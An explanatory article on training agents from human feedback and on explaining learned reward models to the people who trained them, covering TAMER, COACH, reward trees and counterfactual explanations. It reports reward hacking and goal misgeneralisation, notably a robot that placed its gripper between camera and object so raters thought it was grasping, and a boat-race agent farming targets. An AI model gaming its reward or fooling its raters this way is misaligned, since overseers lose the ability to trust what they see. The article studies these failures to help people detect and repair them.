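# Explaining agents trained from human feedback to the people who trained them

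## How people train agents and why the result is hard to check

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, but many tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Most people can tell whether the robot has done the job, but there is no obvious formula for working that out from its sensor readings. Researchers have therefore asked people to rate, correct or compare what the agent does, and used that feedback to train it. By 2023 this had become the main way of fine-tuning large language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of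 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

The person who gives the feedback, the trainer, has told the agent hundreds of times what they like, but what it has learned is stored in the weights of one or two neural networks, which nobody can read. The trainer can see only how the agent behaves in the situations that happened to come up.

### A dog on a grid

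A simplified version of a task from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) helps explain the vocabulary. The numbers are only illustrative. A virtual dog on a grid of square cells should reach a yellow cell quickly without stepping on green ones. The yellow cell is two cells above the dog, with a green cell in between. The straight path takes two steps, and the way round to the right takes four.

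A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here just the cell the dog occupies. An *action* is a move the dog can make. The dog's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is usually a neural network. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, for example −1 for every step, a further −5 for stepping on green, and +10 for reaching yellow.

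The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Going up from the start costs 6 (one step, one green cell), and the next step brings 9, so its Q-value is 3. Going right leads to four ordinary steps and the same arrival, which makes 6. A dog with correct Q-values goes right. These figures assume that the dog knows the way after its first move. If it tended to wander once round the corner, going right would be worth less. (Most systems also discount later rewards slightly; the example leaves that out.)

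When a person trains the dog, it doesn't receive the −5, so it has to infer from the trainer's reactions that green is bad. A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts how much the trainer would approve of a situation or action.

### Ratings, corrections and demonstrations

The most direct kind of feedback is a live rating. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which the trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent keeps a model of the trainer, a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the rating for action $a$ in state $s$. After each key press, it compares the rating with its prediction, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The model does not change when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer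 may only have stopped watching. The agent does not add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already weighed the consequences and that each rating therefore labels the action itself. Because people take time to react, in fast tasks the program spreads each rating over the actions of the preceding moments.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way and nineteen trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of each group could not program, and the experimenters told none of them how the agent learned. By the third game the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game. They started much faster than any of the autonomous methods in the comparison, although some of those reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

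The Tetris model was a weighted sum of features, so a patient person could in principle have read it. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a deep network that works from screen images. Fifteen minutes of feedback was enough to train an agent that beat human players at the Atari game Bowling. But the image-processing half of that network alone has 76,035 parameters, too many for a person to read.

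MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted ratings differently. In their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a rating is a comment on whether an action was better or worse than what the agent usually does. The formal name for this quantity is the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it just follows its policy $\pi$. Take a dog that always crosses the green cell from the start but otherwise knows its way about. Its $V$ at the start is 3, so going right has an advantage of 3 and deserves praise. Once going right has become habit, $V$ is 6 and the same move has an advantage of zero. Praise can fade without undoing the lesson. COACH uses the ratings to adjust the policy directly and learns no reward model, so after training there is only a policy to explain. (An unrelated 2015 method by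 Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, which learns from corrective advice, is also called COACH.)

Depending on which of these two readings the agent uses, praising a behavior can make the agent stop doing it. MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario in which one of them trained a small wheeled robot. Under TAMER, the trainer first taught the robot to stay put when it saw a ball, using a burst of rapid rewards, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so the model lowered its estimate for staying until it fell below the estimate for moving forward, and the trainer had no indication of this.

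Corrections take more work from the trainer, who improves on something the agent did, for instance by nudging a robot arm onto a better path. The reward model then learns to score the corrected version higher. Casper and colleagues note that the result depends on the trainer's skill. In a demonstration, the trainer performs the whole task. The agent can copy the recorded actions, or it can infer a reward function under which those actions would have been the right ones, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. A well-known weakness of copying is that the recordings may not show how to recover from mistakes. For example, a good driver never strays far from the road, so the agent has no record of how to get back onto it. People can't demonstrate some tasks at all, such as controlling a robot that has many joints and doesn't resemble a human body.

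### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues asked less of their raters, who watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair and between half an hour and five hours per task. The agent practised against the current reward model while the program picked new pairs of clips from that practice and updated the reward model with the raters' answers.

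The link between a choice and a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, each summed over all the moments in the clip. The probability that the rater prefers the first clip is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the dog walks straight across the green cell in one clip, for a total of 3, and bumps into a wall before crossing in the other, for a total of 2. The formula puts the probability that a rater chooses the first clip at $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 20.1/(20.1+7.4)$, or about 0.73. If the first clip is instead compared with one where the dog goes around the cell, for a total of 6, the rater chooses the way around with probability 0.95. Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues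 also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Clips worth 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so someone reading the reward model can't interpret a reward of 3 by itself. A comparison also carries little information about how strongly the rater prefers one clip. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which action A is always worth 1 and action B is worth 10, but the rater overlooks B's value 60% of the time and counts it as 0. A wins most comparisons, although B's average is 4 even with those zeros included.

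### The reward model and the policy can fail separately

Such training produces two learned objects, a reward model and a policy. A trainer can ask what the reward model has learned to count as good or how the policy will make the agent act, but answering one question does not answer the other.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) clearly shows that an agent can learn a bad policy from a correct reward. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The game gave a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agents mostly ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning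 that in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what the reward was for. They expect it wherever training is varied enough to teach real skills and an easier goal coincides with the intended one. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. CoinRun didn't involve human feedback, but a perfect trainer who had seen only the ordinary levels would have approved of every run.

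In the opposite case, the reward model is wrong but the policy is sound. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model on a grid where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The model learned something closer to "1 if no goal block is visible". On that grid the two rules give the same reward, because an agent standing on the block hides it. Even on a second grid with two goal blocks, where the model's outputs were badly off, agents trained on it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that this would change if the grid contained an object that deletes all goal blocks, because the model would reward the agent for going to it. They used true rewards as labels, which should have been easier to learn from than human opinion.

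A reward that is wrong but yields good behaviour in the training conditions is a case of *silent misalignment*. It matters most when someone reuses the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and trained new agents on them, using computer-generated preferences instead of human ones. In a simulated running task, the new agents often did badly although the original had done well. As the original agent practised more, it ran better, but the new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. They suggest the likely reason is that nearly all the clips of a practised agent show good running, so the reward model is trained on few examples of getting from bad to good. But when *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test on rewards that its method had repaired with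 feedback, new agents came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. Results got worse only in glucose monitoring, when the new agents trained for much longer than the original had.

### How the errors get in

The choice of examples can lead to a wrong reward. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played like a beginner. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The labels came from a program and contained no mistakes, but the clips did not show enough of the game. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, noise in the stated preferences and a partial view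 of the situation can each make a wrong reward more likely. The agent then moves into situations that the training data never covered, where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. Errors can also reinforce themselves. Casper and colleagues describe how behaviour that the reward model overrates becomes more common in the clips while behaviour that it underrates disappears, so the trainer no longer sees the alternative they would have preferred.

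Trainers' standards also change. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with the dog. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train it to reach the yellow cell as fast as possible while avoiding green cells. Before training began, the experimenters told the workers that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. The bad dog walked through the green cells, the alright dog took an unnecessarily long detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog didn't learn from this feedback, because the experimenters had fixed its behaviour in advance. Each dog behaved as announced for two rounds, then took the "alright" route in the third.

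So the first step of that third round was the same for everyone. Participants who had seen a bad dog gave that step a mean rating of +9.8 (median +24). Those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8. Participants praised or punished the same action in the same place depending on what the dog had done before. A reward model that treats each rating as a fixed fact about the action, as TAMER's does, therefore receives contradictory data even though the trainer is being sensible.

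The experiment only partly supports COACH's interpretation of feedback as advantage. People punished an alright dog that behaved as usual about as much as a good dog that had got worse, even though the alright dog's advantage was zero. Participants had also been told what sort of dog to expect, which real trainers usually haven't. Other work still gives the interpretation some support. Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes experiments by Knox and colleagues in which an agent was designed to behave worse whenever feedback decreased. The agent received more feedback but ended up performing worse.

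*Reward hacking* is a different problem, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward would reject. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) cites an agent in a boat race that collected more reward by hitting targets along the track than by heading for the finish. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, scored badly on the reward they had trained on.

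When the reward comes from human approval, training may go wrong because the human has a limited view of the scene. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a first-hand account of the best-known case, which comes from the same project as the clip comparisons. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the raters approved. The team then added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

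The raters had honestly reported what they saw, so asking them to concentrate harder would have done little. Showing them the finished agent from the same camera would not have been much of a check either. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together. An explanation could have the same defect, since the raters might well have taken "The reward is high when the gripper covers the object in the image" as a description of grasping.

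### What counts as checking

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reports the use of *local explanation* for an account of one choice of action and *global explanation* for a description of the whole policy. For example, "It went right because right was worth 6 and up only 3" is a local explanation, and "It goes round a green cell whenever the detour adds fewer than five steps" is a global one.

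Either can be more or less *faithful*, meaning close to what drives the policy. "The dog avoids green" is easier to remember than the rule about five steps, but it is false wherever the detour is long. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general tension, since people need abstraction and filtering to follow an account of a model, but both make the account less faithful.

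Whether an explanation has helped someone check an agent depends on what they can do afterwards. A feeling of understanding is the easiest result to produce, and a smooth but false explanation can produce it as well as a true one, so a high questionnaire rating is weak evidence that the explanation helped.

Predicting what the agent will do is harder, but the results depend heavily on the test cases. Someone who believes that the CoinRun agent is after the coin will predict it correctly on every ordinary level, where the coin is at the end. The mistake shows only when the person has to name the agent's goal and the test puts the coin somewhere else. Even with such a test, Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to show that their agent was moving right and not heading for the tall wall beside the coin. A person can also guess the goal from the task description without having learned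 anything about the agent.

Spotting a fault means telling a faulty agent from a sound one, or finding the situations in which an agent goes wrong. A person who distrusts every agent will catch every fault, so a fair test also includes sound agents. Repair means changing the feedback, the reward or the training situations so that the agent behaves better, including in situations other than the one that revealed the fault. It is the hardest to fake because it is measured by the agent's behavior rather than by anyone's opinion. But repair does not strictly require understanding. A designer who routinely scattered a few coins would have largely fixed CoinRun without knowing about the fault. More feedback may also improve an agent whether or not anyone understands it, so the comparison group should get the same chance to give feedback, but without the explanation.

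Trainers have some advantages over outsiders in checking an agent. They know what they wanted, which Warnell and colleagues consider the main reason to involve a person. They also remember roughly which situations they judged and what they meant by a hesitant rating, and they have watched the agent change. But they may know no more than anyone else about what the agent perceives. The wheeled robot, for example, acted on image features that its trainer could not see.

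Trainers also bring habits of judgement that an outsider lacks. Their standards shift with the agent's past performance, as they did with the dog, and they may assume that their feedback helped. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped after five games or fewer because they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. Knowing what they wanted probably both helps and misleads trainers. A trainer who meant "get the coin" has good reason to see a run that ends at the coin as an attempt to get it, while a stranger who had never heard of the coin might report that the agent runs to the right.

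## Reading the learned reward before training on it

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the agent at the same time, but it is also possible to train the reward model on people's comparisons first and then train an agent against it. Tien and colleagues trained agents for a million steps on simulated robots, and Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained them for ten million on Atari games. Anyone who finds a mistake in the reward model beforehand avoids wasting that training, and may be able to correct the model with a few more comparisons.

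Kalra and Brown also point out that a policy is tied to one body and one environment, while a reward can carry over to others. Someone who understands the reward can therefore form some idea of how an agent trained on it would act elsewhere, though an agent can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agents did.

### Why a test score is not enough

The usual check on a reward model is to hold back some of the comparisons and see whether the model predicts them. Tien and colleagues showed that this check can reveal little. They simulated a robot arm that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program that knew the true reward labelled 52,326 comparisons for each task. The reward models agreed with the program on 93% to 98% of held-back comparisons.

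Agents trained on these rewards succeeded much less often than agents trained on the true reward. The success rates were 10% against 83% for reaching, 60% against 99% for feeding, and 1% against 97% for scratching. In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward still scored higher on that reward than the agent trained on the true one, so poor training did not cause the failures.

In nearly all the recorded attempts, the feeding robot's spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller gap between spoon and mouth meant a better attempt. The model learned to reward a smaller *signed* gap, which is 10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 when it is at the mouth, and −10 when it is ten centimetres behind it. The model therefore gave the robot a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

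This kind of mistake, called *causal confusion*, happens when the model relies on something that accompanied approved behaviour in the training data but was not the reason for the approval. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens in a reward model. Higher accuracy doesn't reliably fix it. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some models that correctly predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons produced worse agents than models that had less data and correctly predicted 98.5%.

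What a reader looks for also matters. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the data. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, improved the agent a great deal. A list of the inputs the model used would have been a useful warning in that task, but not in feeding, where the position of the spoon does matter and the model used it wrongly. In another version of the feeding task, the model had no information about the food, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. To catch all three errors, a person would have to know which inputs the model has, which it uses, and how it uses them.

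Tien and colleagues found the causes themselves. They measured how much each input changed the predicted reward, and they had the true reward for comparison. A trainer doesn't have the true reward, although they do know what they wanted.

### Building a reward as a tree

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) makes the reward readable by using a decision tree instead of a neural network. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one number in the state or action with a threshold, for example "Is the distance to the goal less than 1.16?" The answers lead to a leaf, which covers a box-shaped region of the possible states and actions, and every moment in that region gets the same reward.

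The method builds the tree from comparisons of *trajectories*, which are recordings of what an agent did over a whole episode. The person says how likely it is that one trajectory is better than the other. The program then gives each trajectory a score so that the differences between scores fit these answers as closely as possible. It uses a model by the psychologist Thurstone that behaves much like Bradley–Terry. An answer of 50% means no difference in score, and 84% means a difference of about 1.

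The next step is to share out each trajectory's score over the regions it passed through. Nobody has said which moments earned the approval, so the program gives every moment an equal share. The reward for region $x$ is the average share of all the moments spent there:

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i N_{xi}\,\mu_i/T}{\sum_i N_{xi}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the score of trajectory $i$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $N_{xi}$ is the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spent in region $x$.

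Suppose the dog on the grid takes two walks of ten steps each. The walk the trainer liked scores 20 and the other scores 0, so each step of the good walk is worth 2 and each step of the bad walk is worth 0. The good walk spends six steps in the right half of the grid and the bad walk spends two, so the right half gets an average reward of 12/8, or 1.5. The left half has four good steps and eight bad ones, so it gets 8/12, or about 0.67.

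The tree starts as a single region and grows by splitting. To measure the error, the program squares the gap between each step's share and the reward of its region, then adds up the squares. With the whole grid as one region, the reward is 1, each of the twenty steps is off by 1, and the total error is 20. Splitting the grid into left and right halves reduces the error to about 16.7. The program tries splitting every region on every input at every threshold that occurs in the data, keeps the split that lowers the error most, and repeats.

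When the tree reaches a size limit, the program removes splits one at a time until one region is left. It scores each tree in this sequence by how well it predicts the original comparisons, minus a small penalty for each leaf, and selects the tree with the highest score. The penalty keeps the tree short enough to read. As new comparisons arrive, the program updates the tree, and a person can follow which regions it has split or merged.

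Equal sharing is the weak point, because a place that agents usually pass through on the way to success gets some of the credit.

### What the first trees revealed

Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four small tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze with lava to reach food, and driving a car to a goal. Each took 600 to 620 comparisons, or about an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons, agents trained on the trees did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In one maze run, the tree's highest-reward region began 7.95 units across and 8.06 units up, and the food began at 8 and 8. Anyone who knew the maze could have confirmed by eye that the region matched the food's location.

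They then surveyed 62 people. The trees built from their answers worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft but failed for the maze and the car. The car sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes drove straight ahead regardless of the goal.

The upper part of the car's tree looked sensible, with a high reward close to the goal and a smaller one at a moderate distance. Further down, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and, inside the corridor, rewarded it for facing away from the goal. This happened because the car always started facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was also on the right. Most of the successful recordings therefore showed it driving straight ahead, and the learned reward came to favour staying in the corridor. Two episodes near the end of training scored in the top tenth on the learned reward. In one the car reached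 the goal, and in the other it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

The learned reward for the maze failed in much the same way. Most recordings that reached the upper third of the maze also reached the food, so the tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third. Once the agent was there, it had no reason to go any further.

Both diagnoses are convincing, but Bewley and Lecue made them, and they already knew that the agents had failed. The 62 participants only supplied comparisons. So the cases show that a designer can trace bad behaviour to a particular branch of a tree, but not that a trainer would have noticed the branch beforehand.

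In another experiment, one person compared trajectories while the agent was still learning. In the first run, the program fixed the reward after 100 episodes. The spacecraft's tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. In the second run, the person spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalised any descent faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer. The change seems to have helped by giving the person more time to react to the agent's behaviour. People could see what had changed by reading the tree, but the repair did not depend on their doing so.

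The trees that came from human answers contained questions only about the situation the agent was in, and none about its action.

### Trees for flying an aircraft

A tree is easy to build with about four inputs. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the approach also works on harder tasks. In a simulator, an agent had to fly in formation with a second aircraft, chase it as it turned at random, or land using it as a reference. A program supplied 1,000 comparisons for each task.

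They also changed how the tree grows. The original method splits wherever the squared error falls most, which is only loosely related to getting the comparisons right. The new version picks the split that corrects the largest number of wrongly predicted comparisons. They measured the performance lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the gap between a random agent and an agent with the true reward. With the new splitting method, the typical loss fell from 28% to 12% for formation flying, from 13% to 4% for chasing and from 6% to 5% for landing. Neural networks lost almost nothing, so the readable trees still did worse, but only slightly in two of the three tasks.

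The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. Bewley and colleagues compared it with the true reward and found that it had learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50. It had not learned that the ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also tested for things that played no part in the true reward, such as whether the gap between the two aircraft was growing, but this probably did no harm and may even have helped the agent learn. One leaf, which contained a single step from a generally successful flight, gave a high reward when the other aircraft was very far away.

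They could trace the low reward for flying below 50 back to the comparisons. That leaf contained only 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons between one of these flights and one that had passed through the neighbouring leaf, the program had always preferred the second. With a human trainer, the comparisons would be a list of the trainer's own answers. If the reward looked wrong, the trainer could check whether they had meant those answers that way. It is hard to see how one could get such a list from a neural network.

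Bewley and colleagues did not test this on trainers, though they planned to work with real human preferences later. Having the true reward printed next to the tree also helped them. Without it, a pilot would have had to notice that the number 20 was missing.

### Trees that can learn from images

Trees of this kind need inputs that each mean something on their own. A reader would learn very little from a question about the brightness of a single pixel. Kalra and Brown therefore used *differentiable decision trees*, in which each question can use the whole image and the answer is a probability.

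At each branching point, or node, the program multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability of going left:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}+b)\big)$$

The inputs are $\mathbf{x}$, the weights are $\mathbf{w}$, and $b$ shifts the point at which left and right are equally likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decision sharper. For the Atari games, Kalra and Brown add a small image-processing layer before this step.

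The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the way. If the first node sends an image left with probability 0.9 and the next does so with probability 0.8, the image reaches the leftmost leaf with probability 0.72. The reward for the image is the average over all leaves, weighted by these probabilities:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x})\, r_{\ell}$$

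If the leftmost leaf has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, the image gets a reward of 0.72. Kalra and Brown tried two ways of setting the leaf rewards $r_\ell$. A leaf can have a probability for each of several fixed reward values, or its reward can take any value between a minimum and a maximum.

Training works as it does for a neural network. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the person's choice. For the two clips worth 3 and 2 in the dog example, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the first and 1.31 if they preferred the second. Because every part of the calculation is smooth, the program can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the loss and adjust all the weights together.

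This average is hard to interpret because every leaf contributes to every reward. After training, the program can instead use only the most probable leaf's reward, called the *argmax* or hard reward. In the example above, the image would get 1 instead of 0.72, and a person could explain that reward by naming two decisions. Kalra and Brown compared both versions.

### A pole on a cart

CartPole is a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left and right along a track to keep a pole balanced on top. In Kalra and Brown's version, the true reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. An episode has 200 steps, so the best possible score is 200.

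The training data came from an agent that moved at random, and a program labelled the comparisons using the true reward. In these recordings the pole usually fell long before the cart got near the end of the track. The comparisons were correct, but they contained almost no information about where the cart should stay.

Kalra and Brown trained a tree with three nodes and four leaves, and a neural network for comparison. Then they trained agents on each learned reward and scored them on the true reward. They ran the test twice, once with the cart starting near the centre as usual and once with it starting between 2.35 and 2.45 units out, at the limit.

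| Reward used for training | Usual start | Start at the track's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, average over leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

From the usual start, an agent trained on the hard tree reward performed perfectly. A trainer who watched it would have had no reason to doubt the reward. From the edge of the track, agents trained on the same reward scored about 8, while those trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program.

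The tree shows why. CartPole's reward depends on only two numbers, the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, so each node can be drawn as a coloured map with one number on each axis. The maps change colour as the pole tilts, but nothing in them marks the cart's limit of 2.4 units in either direction. The model has correctly learned that an upright pole is good, but not that the cart has to stay on the track. A person can see this before any agent is trained on the reward.

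The example is clear partly because it has only two inputs. One could draw a neural network's reward on the same kind of map, and the missing limit would probably be visible there too. A tree should have a greater advantage when there are too many inputs to draw, as in the aircraft tasks, provided the tree stays small. Kalra and Brown also knew what to look for, because they had the true reward and were aware that the recordings were one-sided. A trainer would have to notice that something was missing, and one who had thought only about the pole while comparing clips might see nothing wrong with a tree based only on the pole.

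### What happens when the task grows

Kalra and Brown next used grids in which every cell contained a picture of a handwritten digit, and the digit was the reward for being in that cell. A tree with three nodes was enough for the digits 0 to 3. Maps of the pixels that affected each node showed that one node separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke in the middle. Agents trained on the tree's averaged reward achieved 98% of the best possible result, and those trained on its hard reward achieved 95%.

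With all ten digits, the tree needed four levels of decisions, or up to 15 nodes and 16 leaves. The agents still did well, at 97% and 93%, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how the tree sorted the digits.

The Atari games were harder still, because each input was a stack of four video frames. To understand a node, Kalra and Brown sorted the frames by their probability of going left and compared the two ends of the list. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, frames with many missing bricks were at one end and frames with few at the other. The tree rewarded missing bricks, and there was no sign that it recognised a ball hitting one. This makes little difference in an ordinary game, since bricks only disappear when the ball hits them. But if a game began with half the wall gone, the agent would collect reward for doing nothing.

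In Beam Rider, where the player shoots at enemy ships, the mistake did affect the agents. The tree gave a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot was about to hit a ship, and 0 to frames in which a shot had just hit one. The screen flashes yellow both when a ship is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown concluded that the tree had failed to distinguish the two flashes. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network's reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown had to train those agents to find out.

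This is probably the best evidence that reading a reward can reveal a serious error in advance. It is less straightforward than CartPole because the reader sees a few frames from each end of a list and has to guess how the two sets differ. Kalra and Brown guessed well, but they know the games and the method, and they did not ask anyone else to try.

Agents trained on the trees also performed worse than those trained on the neural network. Averaged over the middle half of the results, agents trained on the neural network scored 49 in Breakout and 255 in Beam Rider. The best scores with trees were 29 and 95, both with the averaged reward. With the hard reward, which is the readable one, the best scores were 17 and 64. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard reward gives the agent too little feedback on its progress. An agent learns more easily when the reward rises gradually as it gets closer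 to success, but a reward with many gradual changes is harder for a person to follow.

### Explaining a reward by changing what happened

If the tree performs worse than the network, one can keep the network and explain it from its outputs. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) do this with pairs of short trajectories that start from the same state. One is what the agent did, and the other is a counterfactual, something it might have done instead. The person sees both, along with the average reward the network gives each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the person may conclude that the network penalises swerving.

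Most of the countless possible pairs would teach a person very little, so Wehner and colleagues score them on six criteria. The rewards should differ clearly, but the two trajectories should otherwise be similar and short. The alternative should be something an agent trained on this reward might plausibly do, and it should begin at a moment when the choice of action matters. Each new pair should also add something to the earlier ones. The program searches for the pair with the highest weighted sum of the six scores. The most thorough search took about 15 seconds per pair.

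Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. The reward model had learned from 1,000 demonstrations by another trained agent. No person took part at any stage, and a second neural network replaced the human reader. It received 800 pairs, described by 46 features the researchers had chosen by hand, and had to predict the rewards of new trajectories.

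Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It learned much more from pairs found by the thorough search than from random ones. So the pairs contain some information about the reward but leave out a good deal. A clear difference in reward was the most useful of the six criteria, and shortness hardly mattered. Wehner and colleagues warn that this could be different for people, who can keep only a few things in mind at once. A person also wouldn't read through 800 pairs. Even a good result would have shown only that a reader can predict the reward, not that they would notice if it were wrong.

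### When other people do the reading

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), by Sanneman and Shah, found no experiment that had compared a broad range of reward explanations with people in several tasks, and no comprehensive way to measure whether someone had understood a reward. Some earlier studies had mainly asked participants whether an explanation was helpful or a robot seemed intelligent.

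The same researchers then ran such a comparison in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Telling people directly what the reward was worked well whether it was simple or complicated. But when the reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Their workload was also higher when they were given all or nearly all of the information. For complicated rewards, a simplified version reduced the workload, and people liked it better. It was also the most effective way to help them understand, apart from direct information.

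This fits what happened to Kalra and Brown's larger trees. But a simplified account may leave out the part that is wrong. Someone summarizing the car's tree might have written that it rewards being near the goal, which is true but would have hidden the corridor. The study measured understanding, workload and people's opinions, so it doesn't show how often a simplified account would hide a fault from someone looking for one.

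In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) let the demonstrator choose a situation, and the program lists how much each feature contributes to the reward there. Suppose a self-driving car has learned only from scenes in which every dog was with a person. Its reward may be right in all of those scenes while giving almost no weight to the dog. If the demonstrator asks about a dog with its owner, the low weight shows that the car might not avoid a dog that is alone. The program then turns to another candidate reward and uses the demonstrator's feedback to improve it. Mahmud and colleagues report better-aligned rewards in five domains. The example is encouraging because a familiar situation exposes an error in an unfamiliar one, although the demonstrator still has to think to ask about dogs.

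In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot point out the part of its reward that was in doubt. Their method measures how much the demonstrations differ. If a person always keeps a coffee cup upright but passes a laptop at many different distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations alone don't show which. The program picks out the features that vary more than expected if the person had been attending to them, and the robot names them in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for more demonstrations.

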